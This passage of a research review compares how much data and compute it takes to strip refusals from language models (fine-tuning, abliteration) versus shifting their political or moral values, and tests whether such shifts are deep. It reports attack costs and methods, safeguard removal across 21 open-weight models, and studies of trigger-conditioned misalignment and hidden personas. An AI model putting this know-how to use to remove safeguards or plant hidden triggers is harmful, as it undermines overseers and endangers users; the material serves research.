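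People also remove refusals by editing a model's parameters directly, which is known informally as abliteration. For models of 22 to 32 billion parameters on one Nvidia H200 GPU, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports a median computing time of 18 minutes with one method and 81 minutes with another. Newer models were not uniformly harder to change. At the $4.50 an hour that Nebius charges for an H100, the median runs would cost $1.35 and $6.08, though an H200 usually costs more.

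Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* puts the computing cost of a fine-tuning demonstration on Kimi K2.5, a much larger model, at less than $500. This figure is second-hand, so it is only a rough guide. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* gives no costs, but reports that a team the university led with the non-profit FAR.AI got past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models it tested.

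### Both costs on one scale

The table converts the example counts into dollars using the formula from the previous section. It assumes 400 tokens per example, four epochs and Tinker's price of $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B. The projects used other models and example lengths and paid other prices, so these figures are not what they actually spent.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 machine-written documents that associate concern for animals with good results. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals, while a version trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million, so the gap may reflect the amount of text as much as its form. The table uses the 5.12 million tokens directly.

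| Change | Study | Training material | Models | Cost on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | Qi and colleagues | 10 examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.01 |
| Refusals removed | 2024 study cited in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | 340 examples | GPT-4 | $0.24 |
| Refusals weakened | Guo and colleagues | 1,000 harmless examples | 16 models | $0.70 |
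| Refusals removed | Microsoft | One prompt | 15 models | Not calculable |
| Political avoidance reduced | Wachter and colleagues | 16 or 33 examples | Llama 3.2 1B | $0.01 or $0.02 |
| Political lean | Graham and colleagues | 50 to 200 examples | GPT-4.1 | $0.04 to $0.14 |
| Political lean | Chen and colleagues | 100 to 1,000 examples | Llama-2-7B | $0.07 to $0.70 |
| Concern for animals | Brazilek and Tidmarsh | About 3,000 documents | Llama 3.1 8B | $2.25 |
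| A population's moral choices | Dickerson and colleagues | 3,960 decisions | Four open-weight models | $2.79 |
| A full character | Maiya and colleagues | 12,000 transcripts | Three open-weight models | $8.45, plus the DPO stage |

Microsoft's count has no price here because the amount of training on one prompt depends on how long the run lasts.

The ranges for refusals and political leans overlap almost completely. The closest comparison is between two studies of GPT-3.5. Qi and colleagues used 10 examples to remove its safeguards, and Wachter and colleagues used two to three dozen to end nearly all of its avoidance of political questions. Political avoidance is itself a kind of refusal, so similar numbers make sense. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples to give GPT-3.5 a political lean, but they did not try fewer on that model.

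For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 15 models in Microsoft's study, the gap looks much larger. The projects that trained it to adopt a character, match a population's choices or care about animals all used thousands of examples. But they may have used far more than they needed. Most value researchers tried only one dataset size, whereas security researchers have a reason to look for the smallest number that works, because it shows how exposed a model is.

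The difference in training cost hardly matters, since even the character costs less than $10 to train at this scale. The difference is probably larger for whole projects, because checking whether a model still refuses takes less work than choosing a set of values and testing whether the model has them.

### One habit or many opinions

Removing refusals may take fewer examples than shifting values because the model already learned the relevant facts in pretraining, and post-training taught it to answer nearly all requests helpfully. Fine-tuning only has to extend that behaviour to the requests it now declines, and the choice between answering and declining is the same whatever the subject. Microsoft's results fit this explanation. After training on one prompt, GPT-OSS-20B became more permissive in every category of a safety test, including those the prompt did not cover.

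A value shift also has to move the model in a particular direction, and do so consistently across subjects that call for different answers. A conservative model, for example, needs positions on both taxes and prisons. The right-leaning economics examples moved GPT-4.1 much further on some subjects than on others.

This argument is weaker for a broad political lean, because left or right is also a single choice if the examples only have to select a speaker the model already knows. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, whether the options are answering and declining or left and right. Choosing among the five positions used by Paschalides and colleagues takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and their models did have trouble separating neighbouring positions.

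Counting bits leaves out the starting odds. A model with well-trained refusals should need more evidence before it stops refusing, just as a left-leaning model does before it turns conservative. Counting bits also leaves out the data needed to make the model consistent, which probably accounts for many of the 12,000 transcripts used to train each character. Still, it suggests that the data and compute needed to shift a model's values depend mostly on how precisely someone wants to specify the new values.

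### The elasticity argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a more general reason why trained behaviour is easy to undo. Post-training data is tiny compared with pretraining data, so they argue that a model resists post-training and returns quickly towards its pretrained behaviour when trained further. They call this "elasticity", and the quick return "rebound".

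In this argument, a language model is treated as a program for compressing text. A good compressor gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token is −log₂ p bits long, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The training loss is also a negative logarithm of probability, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

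Ji and colleagues then treat all the stages of training as one collection of text that the model compresses together. The model's probability for an answer is an average over the datasets, weighted by size:

p(answer) = Σ |Dᵢ| × pᵢ(answer) / Σ |Dᵢ|

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i and pᵢ(answer) is how often the answer occurs in it. Ji and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that adding a small third dataset, such as a fine-tuning file, makes the model worse at compressing both older datasets, but about k times as fast for the alignment data, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times as large, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull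 stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one.

Taken literally, the formula overstates the effect. Suppose a million pretraining passages respond to dangerous requests and 1% of the responses are refusals. Post-training then adds 10,000 examples, all of them refusals. The weighted average gives a refusal rate of about 2% (20,000 out of 1,010,000), but real chat models refuse such requests most of the time. Training happens in stages, and the last stage has far more influence than its share of the data. The formula ignores this order, so its factor of 100,000 is reliable at most for the direction of the effect.

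Ji and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Their proof assumes that the data follow a Pareto distribution, which they have not confirmed, and cost kept them from testing the idea over a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

### What the elasticity experiments found

To test resistance, the researchers trained three Llama base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. The later copies reached a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. However, they had already trained on more of the dataset, so they may have fitted any text of that kind better.

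The rebound experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. The models trained on the most positive reviews began with the highest share of positive text, but that share fell fastest under the negative reviews and ended lowest. The decline slowed after a steep initial drop. The pattern was the same with safe and unsafe conversations.

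The first drop was steeper in larger versions of Qwen, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text. It also appeared when the researchers used DPO for the second stage. The models again lost the effects of their earlier training quickly when the researchers reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and positive ones second.

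### Later work on elasticity

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless examples do the most to pull an aligned model back toward its pretrained behavior. From a set of 15,000 examples, they chose 3,000 that called for large corrections to the aligned model and 3,000 that called for moderate ones. They trained a model on each group and measured how far its answers were from those of the pretrained and aligned versions, where 0 means identical.

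| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large corrections | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate corrections | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large corrections | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate corrections | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with large corrections left both models closer to their pretrained versions and did more damage to safety. Qwen complied with 2.1% of harmful requests in a standard test before this training, 18.4% after the large corrections and 5.8% after the moderate ones. All the sets had 3,000 examples, so the shift back toward the pretrained model depends heavily on which examples a developer uses, and leaving some out can reduce it.

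*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* derives rebound from the training updates themselves instead of from compression. In its simplest version, which ignores any spillover from one text to another, the pull on a trained behaviour is proportional to

−a × N₁ + (1 − a) × N₂

Here a is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, N₁ is the narrowness of those answers, and N₂ is the narrowness of the rest. Narrowness is 1 if the model always continues with the same token and close to 0 if it spreads its probability over many tokens. A negative result means the behaviour weakens when the new training data favours neither kind of answer.

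Suppose a model shows the behaviour 90% of the time and its other answers have a narrowness of 0.1. If the trained answers are nearly uniform, with a narrowness of 0.8, the pull is −0.72 + 0.01 = −0.71. If they vary more, with a narrowness of 0.2, the pull is −0.18 + 0.01 = −0.17, about a quarter as strong. Refusals tend to sound alike whatever the subject, while opinions about taxes, schools and prisons are worded differently. The theory suggests that refusals should weaken more readily than a political lean taught with varied examples. The study's safety experiments varied the diversity of the training data, and their results were consistent with the formula. However, nobody has tested the prediction by comparing a refusal with a political stance.

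This formula does not include pretraining. If both kinds of answer are equally narrow, the pull is towards 50%, so a model at either extreme, aligned or misaligned, drifts away from it. Ji and colleagues' reversed experiment fits this account as well as it fits their own, if a base model writes positive and negative reviews about equally often. The study also found that a model relearns a behaviour faster than it first learned it, so a developer whose customised model has lost its lean could probably restore it with less training than before.

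### Values that pretraining text already contains

Ji and colleagues assume that the pretraining data and the alignment data have separate, independent distributions. This is a reasonable approximation for refusals, since people rarely answer a question online by saying that they cannot assist, but a poor one for politics, because pretraining text contains a lot of progressive and conservative writing. A political fine-tune therefore changes the balance between kinds of text the model was already trained on.

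Elasticity should then pull a model towards the political mix of its pretraining text, whatever that is. A lean towards that mix should take little data and compute to produce and be fairly stable, while a lean away from it should fade under unrelated training. A value that the pretraining text seldom expresses should take the most data and compute to instil and fade the fastest.

The evidence is limited but roughly consistent. The neutral examples that Graham and colleagues mixed in weakened GPT-4.1's rightward shift more than its leftward one, as expected if the model is left of centre by default. However, that default may come from post-training, and OpenAI has not released the base model that would settle the question.

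Concern for animals is a useful case because Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose it partly for how little attention it gets in pretraining and post-training. They report in their abstract that the gain disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, but they write in their list of contributions that it survives conventional fine-tuning, so its durability is unclear. They also did not train a common value in the same way for comparison, so the fading could be ordinary forgetting that would affect any value.

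### Whether the measures are comparable

A refusal rate is simpler than a stance score because a reader only has to see whether the model declined, but a fall in refusals can overstate how much the model has changed. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests for both explicit refusal and safety. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 answers (about 11%). In 92% of those, the model had not explicitly refused, but the judge model still rated the answer safe. A model that stops refusing may therefore give a vague or harmless reply instead of the help requested.

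Researchers have not agreed on how large a shift in stance scores counts as success. The measured shift also depends on the quiz and the judge, as Chen and colleagues found with Llama-2-7B. A study that counted any detectable change in a model's answers as success would need few fine-tuning examples, while one that required conservative answers to 95 out of 100 questions, as a strict refusal test might, could need many more.

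The studies also used different models. Qi and colleagues used their ten examples on a 2023 model that OpenAI is about to retire, and the largest model in Microsoft's test has 20 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues found stronger rebound in larger models, which would make refusals easier to remove from the largest ones, but they tested no model above 72 billion parameters. A fair comparison would use one current model, remove its refusals and shift its politics with 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples each, and report both results as the share of answers that changed.

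### Removing refusals also changes other behaviour

The comparison so far assumes that removing refusals leaves everything else unchanged. Fafuła (2026) tested that assumption in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task with nothing to refuse. Each model played the research director of a fund and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall over the coming week. Fafuła tested the original versions of Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B and copies with their refusals removed. Each of the four models answered five times per case, for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, which makes 21,600 decisions in total. The original models made 10,800 of these and never refused.

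Weekly share price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model should reflect their inclinations rather than skill. The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the unmodified version (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the modified Qwen did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The market rose over the period, but both versions received the same briefings, and the modified models also predicted a rise more often in weeks when the market fell.

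Other traits changed less predictably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the modified Gemma rated its confidence slightly lower than the original did (by 0.008), while the modified Qwen rated its confidence higher (by 0.109). Both used fewer words expressing doubt when criticising their own decisions. Qwen's words for risk and uncertainty fell from 3.5 per 100 to 1.3. When Fafuła repeated a case, the modified models changed their decisions no more often than the originals. The original and modified models were equally poor at predicting the market.

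Fafuła preregistered three predictions, and only the one about optimism was confirmed. Almost no answers from any model fell into the range chosen for the prediction about low confidence. Fafuła fixed the word list for the doubt measure after seeing the data, so that result is exploratory. The work is a draft by an independent researcher that uses one task in Polish, and both modified models came from the same publisher. It also lacks a control with a similar-sized parameter edit made for an unrelated purpose, so any edit of that size might produce the optimism.

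Fafuła handled the model files carefully, discarding one full set of Gemma results after finding that the modified copy had received garbled instructions, then collecting them again. An earlier pilot had suggested that removing refusals makes a model less doubtful, but that result came partly from comparing files compressed in different ways.

If the optimism result holds up, the published prices are for a broader change than just removing refusals. A developer who wanted to remove refusals without changing the model's other inclinations would also have to pay for tests of side effects.

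## Whether a cheap shift is deep or superficial

Most of the results so far show that a model answers test questions differently after fine-tuning. Users will phrase those questions in their own way, argue with the answers and ask about subjects the training file never covered. People who call a shift deep or superficial usually mean how well it holds up under such conditions, and five tests make the idea more precise:

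- Wording: the shift remains when someone rephrases the question or changes its format.
- Reach: the shift appears on subjects that the training examples did not mention.
- Resistance: the model keeps its new stance when a user argues against it or a prompt tells it to answer differently.
- Use: the shift affects how the model reasons and what it decides, as well as the opinions it states.
- Persistence: the shift survives further training.

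For files of a few hundred examples, the evidence is fairly good on reach, partial on wording and nearly absent on resistance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The doubt that a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model deeply goes back to Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and had people compare its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. The fine-tuned model did better than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 examples. People also rated its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), which calls the hypothesis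 an open question.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that success with few examples shows only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis measurable. *Represented but misread* (2026) linked post-training to a decline in one ability, judging whether an AI wrote a given text. The models still represented the text much as before, but in some of them less of that information was available at the point where they answer. The hypothesis therefore held for how the models represented the text, but not for the models as a whole.

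In this hypothesis, "superficial" describes where a behaviour comes from, whereas the five tests measure how well it holds up. If fine-tuning on a few hundred economics answers only selects a conservative voice the model learned in pretraining, the change is superficial under the hypothesis, but the model might still keep that voice through an hour of argument. Another model might learn an entirely new creed and lose it in the next training run. Evidence that fine-tuning teaches nothing new therefore doesn't show whether the resulting behaviour would pass any of the five tests.

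### Wordings and question formats

Scores on the Political Compass, the quiz behind many claims about models' politics, are sensitive to almost any fine-tuning. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small open-weight models on four ordinary tasks, such as classification and summarization. For each task they used one dataset of politically charged text and one of neutral text. They gave the quiz to the original and trained models with ten prompt wordings and several generation settings, for 2,693 completed quizzes in total, and checked whether each trained model's scores differed significantly from the original's. The table totals the results across all models and tasks.

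| Axis of the quiz | Significant shifts after neutral data | Significant shifts after political data |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Economic | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Neutral text moved the scores about as often as political text did, so a changed score alone is poor evidence that a model has acquired a political outlook.

The counts measure how often a shift was detectable, not its size or direction, and with dozens of quizzes per model even a small shift can be detectable. In one case, political data changed Gemma's social score on the classification task far more clearly than neutral data did. Kamal and colleagues also seem to have chosen the political datasets for their subject rather than for a slant towards one side, so their study provides little evidence about files written to push a model left or right. Their results still make a neutral control run essential.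 Graham and colleagues ran one, and most of the shift in GPT-4.1 remained after they allowed for it.

Kamal and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, do not change their answers when the same question is framed differently. But survey researchers have long known that wording affects human answers too. The fair comparison is with how much people's answers change, which Kamal and colleagues did not measure.

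Moral verdicts are also unstable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them. Four untuned models, including GPT-4.1, then assigned blame.

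Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is within the 4% to 13% range of verdicts that changed when the models judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's usual vocabulary, altered 24.3%. On a smaller set of 1,200 cases, the researchers varied the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. Two structured versions of the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

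The effect of retelling may be somewhat smaller than 24.3%, because the researchers also adapted the instructions to each way of telling the story. Verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases, especially those where the model had blamed nobody. Still, a developer who trains a model on moral verdicts and tests it with a single wording can't tell whether the model's outlook has changed or it has only learned to answer that wording differently. An and Du tested on 50 new dilemmas, but in the same two-option format as the training dilemmas.

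Small political fine-tunes do somewhat better. The 200 economics examples moved GPT-4.1 in the intended direction in open-ended answers, forced choices and survey questions, but by very different amounts. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples, and most of its rightward shift disappeared when it was measured with a different quiz and judge.

### What prompts and steering achieve without training

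A prompt can change a model's stated politics without any training, so a fine-tune has to do something that a prompt does not to count as a deep shift. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) prompted seven open-weight models with 200,000 descriptions of invented people, which gave their roles, backgrounds and interests, and had the models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass. The descriptions alone spread the answers of the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters over 14% to 35% of the compass, and those of the largest models over as much as 49%.

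Adding an explicit right-wing authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. A left-wing libertarian label worked as intended on models of 70 billion parameters or more, but moved three of the four smallest models to the right on economics. Prompting is therefore a strong baseline, but it sometimes fails in one direction.

Activation steering is the other baseline. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts through the model and trained a small classifier on the activity of each attention head, a component that relates words to one another. They then identified the 256 heads, a quarter of the total, whose activity best separated the two kinds of text. For each of these heads, they calculated the difference between its average activity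 on liberal and conservative texts, and added a multiple of that difference to the head's activity while the model answered.

The model's position on the compass moved the intended way under all 11 wordings of the prompt, so steering passes a version of the wording test. Steering also worked in four other languages, but it could make many replies unusable. In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers raised the number of unusable replies from fewer than one to about 33 out of 62. At the same strength in English, at most one or two replies became unusable.

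Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged and avoids a training run, but it still needs data. The 2,560 labelled texts are almost 13 times as many as the examples in the economics file.

These baselines explain much of the change in stated opinions, but less of its spread to other subjects or its resistance to being reversed. Five right-leaning economics examples in the prompt barely moved GPT-4.1 on other subjects, while fine-tuning on 200 did move it. The characters that Maiya and colleagues trained into models withstood instructions to drop the role better than prompted characters did, and on average better than steered ones.

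Small fine-tunes pass the test of reach most clearly, but reach can be a misleading sign of depth. A model trained to write in short sentences would do so on every subject without changing its outlook. The economics shift was more than a habit of this kind, because answers to the control questions barely changed.

### Argument and contrary instructions

The most thorough experiments on resistance concern facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false statements as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the parameters, and fine-tuning on documents. For the fine-tuning, a model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook pages and other texts that take the false statement for granted, and the researchers mixed them with as many ordinary web pages.

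In ordinary use, prompting and fine-tuning both got models to act on a false statement. When writing code for a smart oven, for example, the models could be expected to use the wrong temperature. The researchers then told each model that its recent fine-tuning had taught it something false and that it should answer from first principles. In a separate test, a second model argued against the false statement for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the statement, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept it and often tried to persuade their opponent. The parameter edits worked poorly throughout.

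Fine-tuning was less effective at instilling claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify the claim as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it. The two question formats gave opposite results, which is a good reason to test a model's beliefs with more than one.

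Slocum and colleagues also varied the amount of training. The model typically adopted the false statements after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is about 5 to 27 times the training GPT-4.1 received on the economics file. Using a narrower range of document types, with the total fixed at 40,000 documents, hardly affected answers to direct questions but gave much worse results on indirect ones, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A model trained on two hundred answers in one academic voice may therefore do well on a quiz while its wider reasoning stays largely the same.

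They also used probes, small classifiers trained to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity. The simpler probe classified the false statements as true in most cases, whether they came from a prompt or from fine-tuning. But the prompted models abandoned those statements under pressure, so this probe alone would have overstated how deep the prompted change was.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the benefits of fine-tuning from a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Before each document, they put its fact in a marked part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat anything placed there as known. They then tested the model with facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from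 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

When a user asked "are you sure?" and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model trained to trust its prompt kept the fact less often than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about that one fact. Training on the fact itself evidently gave some resistance to push-back that the more general training did not.

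It is unclear whether this carries over to values, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs. A political opinion that millions of people hold resembles their more plausible facts, which were easier to implant and survived better. But many chat models have also learned to stay neutral on politics, and an opponent could appeal to that training, which has no parallel for cake temperatures.

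The direct evidence on values comes from larger datasets. Liu and colleagues used 2,500 party examples, and their consistently slanted models rarely gave in to a suggestion. Maiya and colleagues used 12,000 transcripts for each character. Both studies tested the models with short instructions, and neither included an opponent who gave reasons over several turns. A model that ignores an instruction to change its stance could still change it in response to an argument.

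### Reasoning before answering

A model that really weighs things differently should show it when it reasons. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found a case where reasoning had the opposite effect. Kaplan wanted a test with known precision. One part asks 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access or resources than its task needs, and words each question six ways. The score is the share of answers in which the model declines.

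To measure how much the score varies by chance, Kaplan asked every version of a model the same questions twice. Over 40 versions, the two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. Kaplan then created drift of known strength by fine-tuning on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. Kaplan compared the resulting models with a copy trained only on correct advice.

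The models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. The table shows the change in the self-interest score in percentage points.

| Harmful share of the 6,000 examples | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
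| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the same fine-tuned model looked unchanged with reasoning on and badly changed with it off. In a further experiment at that proportion, letting the model reason for 256 tokens, only a few sentences and usually not enough to finish, reduced the drift from about 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also reduced it somewhat, though that result is less certain. The model did not seem to be hiding bad intentions, because fewer than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

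Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so fine-tuning may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the model's original safety training to influence its answers again. In addition, reasoning raised every version's score, which left less room for the versions to differ, but Kaplan thinks this accounts for only part of a 30-point gap. Training on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation directly.

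The result matters for customised values because most of the files used to train values in the earlier experiments are also plain questions and answers. Someone could fine-tune a reasoning model on conservative opinions, see a large shift with reasoning off, and sell a product whose users hardly notice the shift when they leave reasoning on. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning weakened the shift on questions outside the training file. However, political opinions may survive reasoning better than harmful advice does, since developers train models harder against harm than against taking a side on taxes. Kaplan tested only two small models and used no political data.

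Another of Kaplan's results supports the view that the shift is deep. With reasoning on, placing 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt, written as though the unmodified Qwen had given the answers, moved its self-interest score by less than 1 point. Fine-tuning on 6,000 such exchanges moved it by 12 points in the same setting. The prompt held far fewer exchanges than the training set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it is another case where prompting did not match fine-tuning.

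Most of the evidence on how fine-tuning affects a model's decisions, as opposed to its reasoning, comes from larger files. Paschalides and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples and then had them choose which bills to co-sponsor. Dickerson and colleagues also trained on thousands of examples, then had their models allocate kidneys. The closest result from a small file is the wellness model of Graham and colleagues, which challenged deluded users less. This was a change in how the model treats people, though it had not been trained on the subject.

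### Behaviour that returns under certain prompts

Further training can weaken a shift or merely hide it, and ordinary tests may not distinguish the two. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which causes broad misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. A system prompt asking for answers as Python text, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, made the rate ten times as high. That rate was still only 0.41%, so the later training had removed nearly all of the behaviour.

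Mixing the two kinds of data in one file left much more misalignment. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the file was insecure code. Under the Python prompt, it gave them 22.3% of the time after training on a file with 20% insecure code. The trigger can also be a subject. In a set of 6,000 recipes, the researchers put poisonous ingredients only in fish dishes, which made up 20% of the file. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

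Very few examples can teach a model a persona that it adopts only when the prompt contains a trigger. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions answered in line with Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 questions all included the same unusual formatting instruction. The fine-tuned model called itself ChatGPT in normal use and took on the persona when a prompt contained that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues later reused the dataset.

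Dubiński and colleagues then tried a proposed remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the training prompts so that the odd behaviour looks requested. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely or wholly stopped the model from naming itself Hitler when there was no system prompt. With the sentence in the prompt, the model still named itself Hitler almost every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona in a substantial share of answers, although the rate varied widely between runs. The models had apparently tied the persona to the sentence's wording more than to its meaning.

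A value shift that appears only when the prompt resembles the training data is narrow, and it doesn't give a customer the consistent outlook they paid for. But a shift that seems to have disappeared may still show up on such prompts. This may be true of the rightward economics shift that neutral examples almost erased. The slanted training answers were in dry academic prose, so it would be worth asking that model the same questions in that style. The insecure-code results suggest that some of the conservatism might come back.

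The reversal experiments of Liu and colleagues showed that deliberate retraining removes a lean much more effectively than dilution does, at least on the questions the retraining covers.

### The case on each side

Those who consider shifts from small amounts of fine-tuning superficial can explain nearly all of these results by supposing that fine-tuning changes a model's default way of answering, and that the alternatives were already in the model. This would explain why five examples in the prompt, a description of an invented person or a small change to the model's internal activity can produce similar opinions without training. It would also explain why a different quiz, a few sentences of reasoning or 40 contrary examples can undo much of the change, whereas people's convictions usually survive a moment's thought.

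The argument that these shifts are deep rests on behavior that the training data did not demonstrate. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a hundred remarks about music changed its answers on criminal justice, and models trained to play a character kept its manner when told to drop it. Fine-tuning on enough varied text also gave models false beliefs that they applied in new tasks and defended in debate, while prompting did not. If a new default were superficial because the model already had the material for it, every opinion the model expresses would be superficial, including those it had before fine-tuning, because they all draw on pretraining.

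Both cases are reasonable, but they rest on evidence from different amounts of training data. The best evidence that a shift can resist pressure comes from training on 10,000 or more documents or transcripts, while the smallest training sets that shifted a model's values had 50 to 200 examples. Most likely, a few hundred examples can change a model's default outlook across many subjects, but making the change hard to dislodge takes thousands of varied ones. No experiment has tested this by training the same model on the same values with both amounts and then putting both versions under pressure.

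The table shows how far researchers have taken each test with a file of a few hundred examples or fewer.

| Test | Closest result from a small file | Not yet tested on such a file |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 200 economics examples moved GPT-4.1 the same way in three question formats | Systematic rewording of each question, including changes in point of view |
| Reach | The same examples shifted ten other subjects | Whether the shift on those subjects holds up under pressure |
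| Resistance | None | Several turns of argument, or instructions to drop the stance |
| Use | 100 food-safety answers made GPT-4.1 challenge deluded users less | The same model with reasoning on and off, and political decisions such as votes on bills |
| Persistence | 200 neutral examples in the same file halved the leftward shift and nearly removed the rightward one | Later training on unrelated data, followed by questions that resemble the original file |

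The gap in evidence about reasoning models is the most pressing one for anyone who wants to customise a current model. The best results from small political datasets came from GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 12B, which answer without a separate reasoning phase, but many of the newer models that a developer would now choose have one.
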